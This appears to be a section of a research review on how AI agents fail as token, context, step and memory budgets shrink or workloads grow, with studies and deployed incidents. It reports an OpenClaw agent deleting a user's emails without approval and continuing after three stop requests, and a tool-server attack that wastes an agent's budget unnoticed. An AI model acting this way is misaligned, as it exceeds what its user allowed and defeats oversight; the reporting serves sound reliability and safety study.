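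*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents manage a budget that they can check at any time. Each agent had a single job, such as judging whether products match shoppers' searches, to perform on 2.6 to 5.6 million items. It had ten hours and five million tokens, fewer than two per item, so it had to write a program or train a small model to do the job. The run ended when either the time or the tokens ran out. In 31 of the 60 runs, the agent scored lower than the better of two small models that a fixed script had trained with the same token budget, so being able to check the budget didn't ensure that agents used it well.

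When an agent exhausts its budget, the software scores whatever answers it has saved and fills in the rest with uninformative ones, so the run isn't always ruined. An agent that saves rough answers early and then improves them, like an anytime algorithm, loses only the unfinished improvements, while one that leaves saving until the end can lose everything. On a task of detecting AI-written text, GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 0.500, exactly the score a run gets when the software fills in every answer. The agent may have saved nothing, although useless answers of its own could have earned the same score.

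### When a larger budget makes results worse

In one SceneActBench task, agents had to reproduce the motion of doors, drawers and other moving parts. When the step limit rose from 10 to 150, the change in score ranged from a gain of 6.1 points to a loss of 3.0, depending on the configuration. Where scores fell, later edits may have spoiled earlier work. The loss is small, and each configuration attempted each case only once, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

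Wiedmann and colleagues, who gave coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes, report that an agent's settings can interact strongly enough to reverse the direction of an effect. Extra time may therefore help one configuration and hurt another. One of their tasks, answering astronomy questions, suggests how this could happen. The agents could use a specialist model that was worse at the questions than their own underlying models. One of these underlying models scored 96.7% without tools, but the agents averaged 68.5%, close to the specialist's 67.1%. An agent short of time might answer the questions itself, while one with more time could get the specialist working and rely on its worse answers. These averages combine all three time limits, so this is only a possible explanation.

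Wiedmann and colleagues compute scores only for runs that finish, so an average can also get worse when the agent hasn't. Suppose 50 of 100 runs finish within five minutes and 45 of those are good, while 90 finish within 20 minutes and 63 of those are good. With the longer limit, the share of good results among finished runs falls from 90% to 70%, but the number of good results rises from 45 to 63. R_fail(B) avoids this problem if failing to finish counts as a severe error.

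The failure rate can both rise and fall as the budget is cut, so low rates at two budgets don't guarantee a low rate between them. A common shortcut for finding a threshold is to repeatedly halve the range between a budget that works and one that fails, but for the same reason this can miss a second range of bad budgets.

### Which limits produce a cliff

The next table compares the shapes of the curves as the limits tighten.

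| Limit | Shape | Does the spread of needs explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer, Qwen3-8B on GSM8K | Steep, losing 39 points between 512 and 256 tokens | Mostly |
| Reasoning and answer, Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K | Slope, losing about 25 points with each halving from 2,048 to 512 tokens | Probably |
| Thinking only, GSM8K | Flat down to 256 tokens | Unclear, because the work can move into the answer |
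| Hidden reasoning and safety score, o3 | S-shaped, with no valid scores at 16 tokens | Probably |
| Steps, SceneActBench | Mostly a slope, but different for each task | Only partly |
| Searches and page visits, BrowseComp | Nearly flat | Yes at high limits, which few runs reach |

Output lengths explain most of Qwen3-8B's sudden drop in accuracy. On GSM8K, 37.4% of its outputs finished within 512 tokens but only 1.4% finished within 256, so halving the cap from 512 to 256 cut off another 36% of outputs. The 9B model's accuracy fell more steadily, from 66.8% at 2,048 tokens to 41.8% at 1,024 and 15.5% at 512, which suggests that its output lengths varied more.

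Some AIME runs finished after a few thousand tokens, but others might never have finished. If so, the failure rate would level off at a high value however large the budget became.

In SceneActBench, each useful edit can bring the scene closer to the target, and partial work earns partial credit. Agents therefore don't need a fixed number of steps to succeed, and scores tend to fall gradually as the step budget is cut. If an operator accepted only scenes above a certain quality, the acceptance rate for the same runs could fall much more steeply.

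An agent can also need fewer searches when it can see its limit. The search agent that saw its remaining budget got about as many answers right with 8.5 searches as the standard agent did with 14.2.

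## Experiments that raise the load while the budget stays fixed

An agent can collapse even if its operator never cuts a budget, because the work can outgrow what the agent has. If a task fails whenever its need, N, exceeds the budget, B, multiplying every task's need by k gives a failure rate of:

P(kN > B) = P(N > B/k)

Doubling the load then has the same effect as halving the budget. Raising the load is easier for testers, because anyone can lengthen a task or add files to a folder, while shrinking a cache requires access to the model's internals.

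Raising the load is not equivalent to cutting the budget when harder tasks also demand more skill. A bigger cache won't help an agent that can't work out the right order for a ten-step repair. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks in four domains and found that planning errors and memory failures both became more dominant as the tasks grew. Of the two, only memory failures resemble the effects of a budget shortage.

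*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tries to increase the load on agents by adding prerequisites and longer routes to information, while keeping each task's objective the same. Success fell in all 18 comparisons, across six models and three benchmarks. But errors can also compound over longer routes, so these results don't isolate a shortage of any one resource.

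*WorkWorlds* (2026) separates the causes better. Agents did the same office tasks either in a small environment built for the task or inside a whole simulated company. The evidence was harder to find in the company, where 175 checks failed because the agent never reached it, compared with 63 in the small environment. The larger environment apparently didn't make the evidence harder to use, since agents that found it passed 84.2% of checks in the company and 82.7% in the small environment.

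### A sharp boundary in tracking the world

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) reports the clearest collapse under load. It tests how well agents keep track of a changing situation in three simulated environments. In GraphNav, the agent moves through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls tools that need the outputs of earlier tools. In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order.

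Song and Cai varied two properties of these tasks. *State size* is the number of things the agent must track, such as rooms, containers and items. *State dependency* measures how many conditions the current state must meet before an action is valid. They tested state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 at four levels of dependency, running 100 episodes of at most 40 steps for each combination.

In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at size 5, did worse at size 10 as dependency rose, and never succeeded at size 20 or 40. In GraphNav, size and dependency both affected success, so the boundary between success and failure ran diagonally across the grid. In ToolDAG, higher dependency lowered success even at size 5.

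A fixed error rate for each tracked item can't explain the StatefulPuzzle result. A hundred successes in a hundred episodes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If the error rate per item stayed the same, quadrupling the number of items would raise the failure rate to at most 12%, but the observed failure rate was 100%.

Song and Cai go further, arguing that accumulated errors should produce a relatively gradual decline and that a sudden decline is evidence of a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. This doesn't follow, because errors compounding over 40 steps can also produce a sudden decline if the error rate per step rises quickly enough with load. The step limit may also contribute if larger puzzles take more steps to solve.

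In a finer scan of state size at the lowest dependency, the boundary was 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini had the highest boundary even though it is smaller and generally weaker than GPT-4o, so an operator can't infer an agent's boundary from its model's general ability. This result is at odds with the claim in the paper's abstract that stronger models reach the boundary later.

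### The agent's record fails first

At each step, Song and Cai's agent updates a structured record of the world and plans its next action from it. The simulator stores the true state, so Song and Cai could compare the record with it. They counted the record as failed once its agreement with the true state, averaged over a few steps, dropped below half.

In failed episodes near the boundary that had both a failed record and an invalid action, the record failed first in 71–78% of cases, depending on the environment and model, and in the same step as the invalid action in another 22–26%. The action came first in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps. The records were still 79–88% accurate on average three steps before the first invalid action, and 37–46% accurate by the time of that action.

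This suggests that many of the invalid actions were sensible given the agent's false beliefs about its environment. A stronger test would be to correct the record just before the expected failure and check whether the agent recovers. The order also applies only to episodes with an invalid action, and an agent can fail without one by running out of steps.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, checking the record would give an earlier warning than waiting for a rejected tool call. But two steps isn't much time, and the true state may be hard to obtain outside a simulator.

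### What "phase transition" means

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a material as temperature or another *control parameter* crosses a critical value. At normal pressure, heating water from 97°C to 98°C changes little, but it boils at about 100°C. In theory, the change is perfectly abrupt only in the *thermodynamic limit*, as the number of particles grows without bound. In a finite system, the transition is steep but smooth, and it narrows as the system grows. A kettle of water holds so many molecules that the transition looks perfectly abrupt, but a puzzle with 20 objects is far from the thermodynamic limit.

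Song and Cai therefore claim only a *finite-grid phase transition*, which requires a high success rate at one tested size, a low rate at the next, and a large enough drop between them. Their main statistical test is whether the drop exceeds 30 percentage points. Since each size on the main grid is double the one before, a steady decline between 10 and 20 objects could also pass. They don't estimate critical exponents, which describe how a system behaves near its critical point, or show that the transition narrows as any quantity increases. Their results support the term "sharp collapse", but the comparison with boiling water adds little evidence.

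Their choice of environment also favored finding a cliff. They used StatefulPuzzle for the confirmatory tests because it was the only candidate to pass a pilot, which required both models' success rates to drop by at least 20 percentage points between neighboring dependency levels. With ten episodes per level, that is a difference of two successes. The selection can't fully explain the results, because the pilot varied dependency and the clearest boundary appeared along state size.

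### Memories that fill with irrelevant sessions

An agent that works for someone over months accumulates records of old conversations, most of them irrelevant to the current question. Shao and colleagues simulated this by holding the relevant evidence fixed and adding up to 400 irrelevant sessions, which increased the average history from 4,200 tokens to about a million. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on the LongMemEval benchmark, where success means answering correctly within two searches.

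| Memory system | Success, no added sessions | Success, 400 added | Wrong within two searches, 400 added | Over two searches, 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiCoMemory | 78.6% | 78.5% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| HippoRAG | 82.6% | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 37.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 83.6% |
| MemOS-text | 41.6% | 2.8% | 28.2% | 69.0% |
| MemOS-Tree | 42.0% | 2.4% | 93.2% | 4.4% |

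Under the same load, LiCoMemory's score did not drop, HippoRAG's fell by 19 points, and the scores of both MemOS versions fell almost to zero. HippoRAG searches once and returns a fixed number of passages, so the irrelevant sessions probably crowded out the relevant ones. With Mem0, the agent mostly kept searching past its limit.

The shape of the decline is less certain. HippoRAG's success rate with the largest model, Qwen3-235B, stayed above 70% until 300 sessions had been added and ended at 68.8%, which looks gradual. But the first increase, from about one session to 101, is so large that it could hide a sudden drop at 20 sessions. The size of the decline also depends on the benchmark. On LoCoMo, adding the same 400 sessions lowered HippoRAG's and LiCoMemory's scores by only 0.7 to 3.2 points.

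Added load was not equivalent to a smaller search budget for these agents, because allowing more searches did not undo most of the damage. When Shao and colleagues rescored the MemOS-Tree runs with a limit of six searches instead of two, Qwen3-32B gained nothing. Qwen3-235B rose from 26.6% to 37.8%, still far below the 68.4% it had scored within two searches before the history grew.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, found a similar problem in agents that had worked through 50 sessions. One memory system they tested keeps the raw history and searches it for relevant passages. Its accuracy fell by 37 points between sessions 8 and 50, even though it still held every fact and none of the facts had changed. The agent increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. It rarely said that it didn't know, though the prompt discouraged this by asking for a bare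 value.

The drop was 37 points with both GPT-4o mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna, because a better model still can't use a passage the search doesn't return. In longer tests, where facts changed repeatedly, accuracy fell once a fact had more versions than one search could return. An operator could calculate roughly where this threshold lies.

### A collapse caused by an input limit

Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks in an environment called PropWorld. Every 250 tasks, they tested each agent on the same 50 held-out tasks. Three of the memory designs had a size limit. A fourth kept everything and inserted all of it into every test prompt.

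GPT-5.4-mini accepts at most 272,000 input tokens. With this model, the unlimited memory reached 258,952 tokens after 2,000 tasks and 291,064 after 2,250. Success was 4–8% up to 2,000 tasks and zero from 2,250 onward. The provider rejected the 2,400 calls that exceeded the limit, and the test counted them as failed tasks.

The model never processed these prompts, so the zeros don't measure how well it would have understood them. A plot of the results could easily be misread as showing an agent whose memories had become too confusing to use. The drop was also small, since a success rate of 4–8% is only two to four tasks out of 50. An agent with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 50 tasks about 13% of the time, so a single zero would have been weak evidence of any change. Twelve zeros in a row, together with the error logs, are conclusive evidence.

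Here, raising the load was almost exactly equivalent to cutting the budget. Holding the memory at 258,952 tokens and lowering the input limit to 250,000 would have caused the same rejections. The collapse was sudden because every test prompt contained the same huge block of text, so all 50 tasks exceeded the limit at almost the same point.

Token counts would have predicted the overflow. A straight line through the memory's size at the first two checkpoints crosses the limit at task 2,055, and interpolation between the later checkpoints puts the actual crossing at about task 2,102. Gupta and colleagues had trained classifiers on more elaborate statistics, such as how similar the stored memories were to each other, but these did badly on PropWorld. They raised false alarms in 56.9% of their judgments on the size-limited memories, which showed no catastrophic decline, and detected the overflow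 in only 18% of judgments made after success had already reached zero.

To diagnose a collapse, the tester should therefore first check whether the model received its input and returned an output. If it didn't, the tester should shorten the input to fit, rerun the same tasks and see whether the agent succeeds again. Agents can also get worse well inside their limits. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents in environments with descriptions of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, reports weaker reasoning, weaker instruction following and hallucination.

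If the calls went through, replacing parts of the memory system with perfect versions can narrow down the cause. Zhu and colleagues first run the agent normally, then give it the right items from its own memory, and finally give it the relevant passages from the original history. Suppose accuracy is 50%, 70% and 95% in the three conditions. Failed searches then account for 20 points of the loss and poor storage for 25. The remaining 5 points come from questions the agent answered wrongly even with the evidence.

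### Decline as tasks get longer

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for gradual decline. Mittal tested nine models at several task lengths on four kinds of task, such as updating account balances or applying a series of edits to a string. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three shapes of decline. A geometric decline, which a constant chance of error at each step would produce, fitted best in 28 of them. A threshold fitted the other eight better.

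The decline was steepest on the task closest to an agent's real work. In that task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, revealing each link with a tool call. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
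| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Success doesn't appear to fall geometrically in all of these rows. If Qwen2.5-72B were equally reliable at every link, its 87% success rate on eight-link chains would imply about 75% on 16-link chains, but it succeeded on only 13%. Judging by the percentages, each cell covers only about 15 attempts, but the gap is still too large to be chance. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long episodes to 44% in the last third, which contradicts a constant error rate.

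Mittal's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. They put success at 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred, supposedly from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models might give figures like the published ones.

Mittal also tested load and budget together. On the three kinds of task without tool calls, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 36% when the agent kept its full history and by about 50% when it had a shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context doesn't. It is plausible that the number of steps causes it, but the shortened history also left out some of the agent's earlier work, so the comparison can't show that a long context is harmless.

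*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reports a sharp drop in all four of its domains after a period of stability or slow decline, but the figures for its robot-arm tasks don't fit that description. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer, so the largest drop came with the first increase in length. The model also had to write its whole plan before the simulator ran any of it, so it couldn't notice a dropped block and pick it up again, as a real agent could.

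### Failed actions left in the context

An agent adds to its own load when a tool call fails, because the call and the error message usually stay in the context for the rest of the episode. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how success varied with this buildup, using Qwen3-8B on simulated household chores in ALFWorld. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of episodes with no failed actions and in 6.7% of episodes where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history.

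Most of that 33-point gap probably has other causes. Hard tasks produce more failed actions and would have a lower success rate anyway, and each failed action uses up one of the agent's 20 turns. To isolate the effect of the failed turns' text, the researchers paused episodes partway through and inserted one to three failed turns, without changing the state of the household or the number of turns left. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length.

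| Turns inserted a quarter of the way through | Change with failed turns | Change with neutral turns | Extra loss from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 points | −0.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 2 | −5.7 points | −3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 3 | −8.2 points | −5.6 points | 2.6 points |

Insertions halfway through the episode gave similar results, with an extra loss of 2.0 to 3.0 points. The controlled effect of failure is therefore about a tenth of the raw gap or less. When two or three turns were inserted, most of the harm came from the added text itself, which is another reason to doubt that context length is harmless.

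Removing one real failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The two results come from different sets of episodes, since only episodes with at least two failures qualified for the second, so the larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that failures become much more harmful as they accumulate. In the insertion experiments, which would be a fairer test, success fell by a few points with each added failure, with no similar jump.

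## What has been seen in deployed agents

The travel company AwardWise runs an agent that finds flights people can book with loyalty points. A customer might search for flights from Frankfurt to Bangkok, then narrow the results to flights with two free seats, and then to afternoon departures. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) measures how often the agent shows the right flights as the table of results grows.

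Hoang compared two designs. In the older one, from the sample program AwardWise built its product on, all the search results go into the model's context, and the model writes out the table again after each request. In the deployed design, the results stay outside the context. The model only turns each request into filter settings, and ordinary code picks the matching flights and displays them.

Hoang rebuilt the older design and tested both on scripted conversations rather than with live customers, using saved results from real searches. A reply counted as correct only if it had the right number of flights and every checked detail matched. Over 24 conversations, run three times each, the deployed design got 92.3% of 339 replies right and the older one 45.7%.

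To isolate the effect of table size, Hoang took the first 5 to 100 flights from six routes and always asked for the afternoon departures. The next table gives the share of correct replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 18 runs at each size. The last column is calculated by assuming that the model has a 2.8% chance of mishandling each flight.

| Flights in the table | Deployed design | Older design | Constant error rate per flight |
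|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 83% | 87% |
| 10 | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| 25 | 100% | 44% | 49% |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 24% |
| 100 | 100% | 6% | 6% |

Despite the word "collapses" in the title, the decline is gradual and has no clear threshold, as Hoang acknowledges. The curve also roughly matches a constant error rate per flight, but the errors don't fit that explanation. In three runs with 100 flights from Frankfurt to Bangkok, the correct answer had 42 flights and the model listed 20, 30 and 34. With independent errors at 2.8% per flight, it would usually have missed one or two. The model was leaving out large parts of the table, so the curve's match to a constant error rate doesn't establish how the errors arise.

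Individual models may fail more suddenly. On one route, with six runs at each size, Hoang puts the threshold below 10 flights for GPT-4o mini, at 10 to 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at 50 to 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined gradually and still got half its replies right with 198 flights. These thresholds may not hold on other routes, since Flash's accuracy was already below 50% at 25 flights when Hoang pooled all six routes.

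The other half of the title, "not turn count", is mostly right. Hoang placed small, medium and large tables at different points in a conversation and found that size had a large effect, while position had no detectable overall effect. But when large tables came first, accuracy on small tables fell from 92% to 75% and then 58% at later positions. Failures could also carry over into later answers. In one conversation the model listed only 55 of 74 flights, then filtered that incomplete list and gave 45 afternoon departures instead of 11.

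Moving the table out of the context helped more than using a better model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the older design got 72.0% of replies right in the 24 conversations. The deployed design got 92.3% right with the cheaper Flash, at about a twelfth of the cost. Most of its remaining failures came from wrong filter settings, and a model that misreads requests will still do badly. GPT-4o mini got only 67.0% right with the deployed design.

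### A small cut to a long prompt

DoorDash has an agent that answers merchants' questions about their sales and can change their data. Its instructions and tool descriptions came to 36,336 tokens. In *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026) shortened this text with GEPA, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to an agent's failures. They rejected any version that broke a mandatory rule, and used length only to choose between versions that scored equally well.

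They then compared the original and shortened prompts on 196 held-out tasks, running each task five times.

| Agent's model | Tokens after the cut | Removed | Change in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33,567 | 7.6% | +11.8 points (7.3 to 16.4) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34,380 | 5.4% | +1.6 points (−0.1 to 3.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35,077 | 3.5% | +0.6 points (−0.7 to 2.1) |

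The intervals make a loss of more than about one point unlikely on tasks like these. Claude's gain doesn't show that shorter prompts are better, because GEPA also changed the wording to fix failures. A rewritten prompt as long as the original might have done just as well.

These cuts are far smaller than those in laboratory sweeps. Even the smallest cut in *Control Under Compression* removed 25% of the instructions, and the best methods still performed almost as well as before. A harmless cut as small as DoorDash's is consistent with either gradual decline or sudden collapse. It also doesn't show that a larger cut would fail, since the search never put length ahead of correctness.

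Even this cautious search nearly lost a rule. One rewrite deleted the instructions on when to pass a store's ID to the sales tools, and an automatic check rejected it. A later rewrite inherited the deletion, but the check missed it. The check covered only the tasks sampled in that round, so it could miss the deletion of a rule that none of them required.

### Three cuts in Claude Code

In early 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributed the problem to three changes. The company had made two of them to reduce delays and one to make the agent less wordy.

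| What Anthropic cut | When | What went wrong | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent | Complaints soon after the change, and a slight loss in internal tests |
| Earlier reasoning in the history of sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | A bug that engineers found in the code |
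| Length of answers, to 25 words between tool calls and 100 at the end | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The cause is clearest for the lost reasoning. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its own use of the product, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

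The deletions also prevented the server from reusing its stored copy of the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which would mean that a change intended to reduce token use increased it.

It is harder to tell how much harm the lower reasoning effort did. Anthropic's tests had found only a slight loss, and Claude Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking" shortly before, in early February, which lets the model decide how much to reason instead of following a fixed budget (Fortune, 2026). Complaints in early March could therefore reflect either change, or both.

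One user's analysis dated a 67% drop in reasoning depth to late February, before the default effort changed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) and pointed out that a new display setting hid reasoning from saved transcripts without reducing it, which had probably distorted the analysis. But he also listed adaptive thinking among the changes that would have affected how much the model reasoned.

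The evidence on answer length comes from an experiment in which Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and reran its evaluations. Several weeks of earlier testing had found no problem, and the 3% drop appeared in only one of a broader set of evaluations. Repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues showed that differences of that size can occur by chance, but this drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic attributes the harm to the length limit combined with other prompt changes, so the limit might have been less harmful alone.

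### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she should archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails without her approval. Yue's posts, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) collected, include a screenshot in which she tells the agent three times in three minutes to stop, while it keeps running commands. She then ran to the computer it was running on.

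According to Goldman (2026), the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction to wait. Nobody had cut the agent's budget, so if she is right, the failure came from a heavier load.

Compaction is a plausible but unproven cause. To confirm it, someone would have to check whether the summary lacked the instruction, then rerun the task with the instruction restored. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

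It is also unclear how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot targets everything older than February 15 that isn't on a list of emails to keep.

OpenAI had already found problems with compaction in its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that OpenAI began because of public complaints, although neither its main product metrics nor its employees' own use had shown a decline. OpenAI found no single large cause, but its evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A growing share of sessions were also using compaction, so average quality could have fallen even if each compaction was as good as before.

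Tibo does not quantify this effect. Longer sessions usually need more compactions and may involve harder work, so the comparison is informative only if the evaluations kept the work the same, as Min and colleagues did. OpenAI changed Codex so that it no longer summarized its own summaries, and added a warning about long conversations. It also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse and found a bug that made some replies switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions.

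Similar damage can have causes other than a shortage. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about cases where GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to use a setting called HOME to define a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. Someone who saw only the missing files might have blamed compaction.

### Why incidents don't give a curve

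These incidents show that deployed agents fail after losing instructions, history or room to reason, and that users may notice before the provider's tests detect the problem. They can't show how the failure rate changes with the budget, because a report usually covers only one budget, or the budgets before and after a change. Hoang could plot a curve only by running the same request on tables of different sizes, which operators rarely do with live work.

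Complaint counts also don't give a failure rate unless we know how many episodes there were and how many failures went unreported. Suppose an operator receives 50 complaints in a week with 50,000 episodes. If every user with a failed episode complains, the failure rate is 0.1%. If only one in a hundred does, it is 10%. Complaints about Codex could have risen even if the failure rate had stayed the same, because it was gaining users and people were using it more often.

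Operators sometimes run agents at several budgets at once, but comparing the failure rates can mislead. Claude Code's users could switch back to high effort, although most kept the medium default. Those who switched may have had harder tasks, so their failure rate could be higher even if the extra reasoning helped. The comparison would be fair only if the operator had assigned effort levels at random.

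Incident reports probably make sudden collapse look more common than it is. Yue could see her agent deleting emails, but an AwardWise customer would have no reason to complain about a flight that the agent silently left out. Software checks wouldn't catch the omission either, because the shortened table still has a valid format. Slow declines are also easier to overlook. Anthropic found the early complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, even though each of its three changes took effect on a single day.

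## How to test a deployed agent and soften its collapse

Incidents rarely show how close an agent is to its threshold, so the operator has to measure this. The first step is to list every budget that can shrink while the agent is deployed, including those that can shrink without the operator choosing to cut them. A busy server may keep less of each agent's cache, a provider may lower the default reasoning effort, or customers may write longer messages, so that the same context limit covers less of each conversation.

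The tester then sweeps each budget separately, going well below the lowest value expected in service, until the agent clearly fails.

### Why a pass says little about the next budget down

An agent can pass a test with only one copy of each fact left, or with room for only one failed call, and the next budget cut can remove that copy or that room. Running more episodes of the invented agent S with 40% of its cache would give a more precise failure rate at 40%, but it would not reveal the jump in failures at 30%.

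Passing a test at one budget is better evidence about larger budgets than about smaller ones, because failures usually become rarer as the budget grows. However, in the experiments on system prompts, leakage was worse at intermediate compression than at the highest levels.

If agents share a server or keep long-term memories, the tester should also raise the budget again without restarting anything, to check that the agents recover.

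### From a measured curve to a budget

Suppose an airline wants to lower its support agent's context limit from 32,000 tokens and can tolerate severe errors in up to 3% of episodes. It tests 600 flight changes and 600 refunds at each limit, running each task once. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Context limit (tokens) | Flight changes that fail | Refunds that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
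| 24,000 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 18,000 | 1.5% | 9% |
| 16,000 | 2.0% | 38% |
| 12,000 | 7% | 81% |

If nine in ten customers want a flight change, the overall failure rate at 18,000 tokens is 2.3%, which looks acceptable even though 9% of refunds fail. The airline therefore needs a separate curve for each type of task. It should also plot each type of error separately, because wrong refunds and malformed tool calls may have different thresholds and remedies.

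For refunds, the smallest limit that passes is 20,000 tokens. The measured failure rate there is 1.5%, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 2.8%, just within the tolerance. Refunds clearly fail the test at 18,000 tokens.

The airline then adds a margin for load. According to its records, conversations in the busiest weeks are 25% longer than those in the test. If each task's token needs grow in proportion, a limit of 25,000 tokens in a busy week is equivalent to 20,000 in the test. A single tool result can also add 2,000 tokens before the software can react, so the airline sets the limit at 27,000. This saves 16% of the original context, instead of the 38% that the test alone seemed to allow.

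A standard margin might not have been enough. For teams of agents, Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected costs. Adding 10–15% to 20,000 tokens gives 22,000 to 23,000, which in a busy week is equivalent to 17,600 to 18,400 in the test. By interpolation from the table, about 7–15% of refunds would then fail. The same shortfall would do less harm if performance declined more gradually.

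Before release, the airline should run new episodes at 27,000 tokens with conversations that are actually 25% longer. Longer conversations also give errors more chances to compound, so scaling the budget may understate the failures. The episodes should be new because the smallest budget to pass a sweep may have passed by chance.

Changing the model, compressor or prompt can move the threshold, so the airline has to retest after each change. To save runs, it can first test only the chosen limit and the two limits on either side of the old threshold. If any of these results has changed noticeably, it has to repeat the whole sweep. Checking only the chosen limit could miss a threshold that has moved most of the way toward it.

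### Cutting two budgets at once

Budgets often tighten together. For example, a long conversation fills the context and uses up tool calls. The seven kinds of budget in this report make 21 pairs, and a tester can start with the few pairs likely to tighten at the same time in deployment.

Suppose cutting either of two budgets alone makes 5% of tasks fail. If neither cut changes how much of the other resource a task needs, cutting both should make between 5% and 10% fail, depending on how much the two sets of failing tasks overlap. A failure rate clearly above 10% suggests that one shortage makes the other worse.

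Cutting context and tool calls together can easily do more harm than either cut alone, because an agent with a shortened history may have to look things up again. A limit on calls that is harmless with the full history could then make most runs fail, and testing each cut separately would miss this.

The tester can first set both budgets to their lowest expected values. If the agent passes over enough episodes to be sure, there is less need to test the milder combinations. If it fails, the tester has to vary the budgets separately to find out why. Ye and Tan's experiment with logic puzzles shows why this is necessary, because it changed reasoning and time together. The "urgent" setting turned off extended reasoning and allowed 8 seconds, while the "balanced" setting used medium reasoning and allowed 30. The model solved 70% of puzzles in the urgent setting and 86% in the balanced one, but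 26% of urgent runs timed out, compared with 10% of balanced runs. If every timeout was a failure, only 4% of runs in either setting failed for other reasons, so the shorter time limit could explain the whole difference.

*R^3-Bench* includes a better way to tell whether models do worse because they have to divide a budget or because their context is longer. Its models did worse when six problems shared one budget, but those contests also put more text in the context. In a further test, the models still saw all six problems but had to solve only one, with a generous budget of its own. The extra text didn't consistently lower their scores, so dividing the budget is the more likely cause.

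### Attackers who use up the budget

An attacker can push an agent past its threshold by making it waste its budget. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that modifies an ordinary tool server so that the agent calls the same tool repeatedly and writes long outputs. The agent still completes its task, so tracking its success rate does not reveal the attack.

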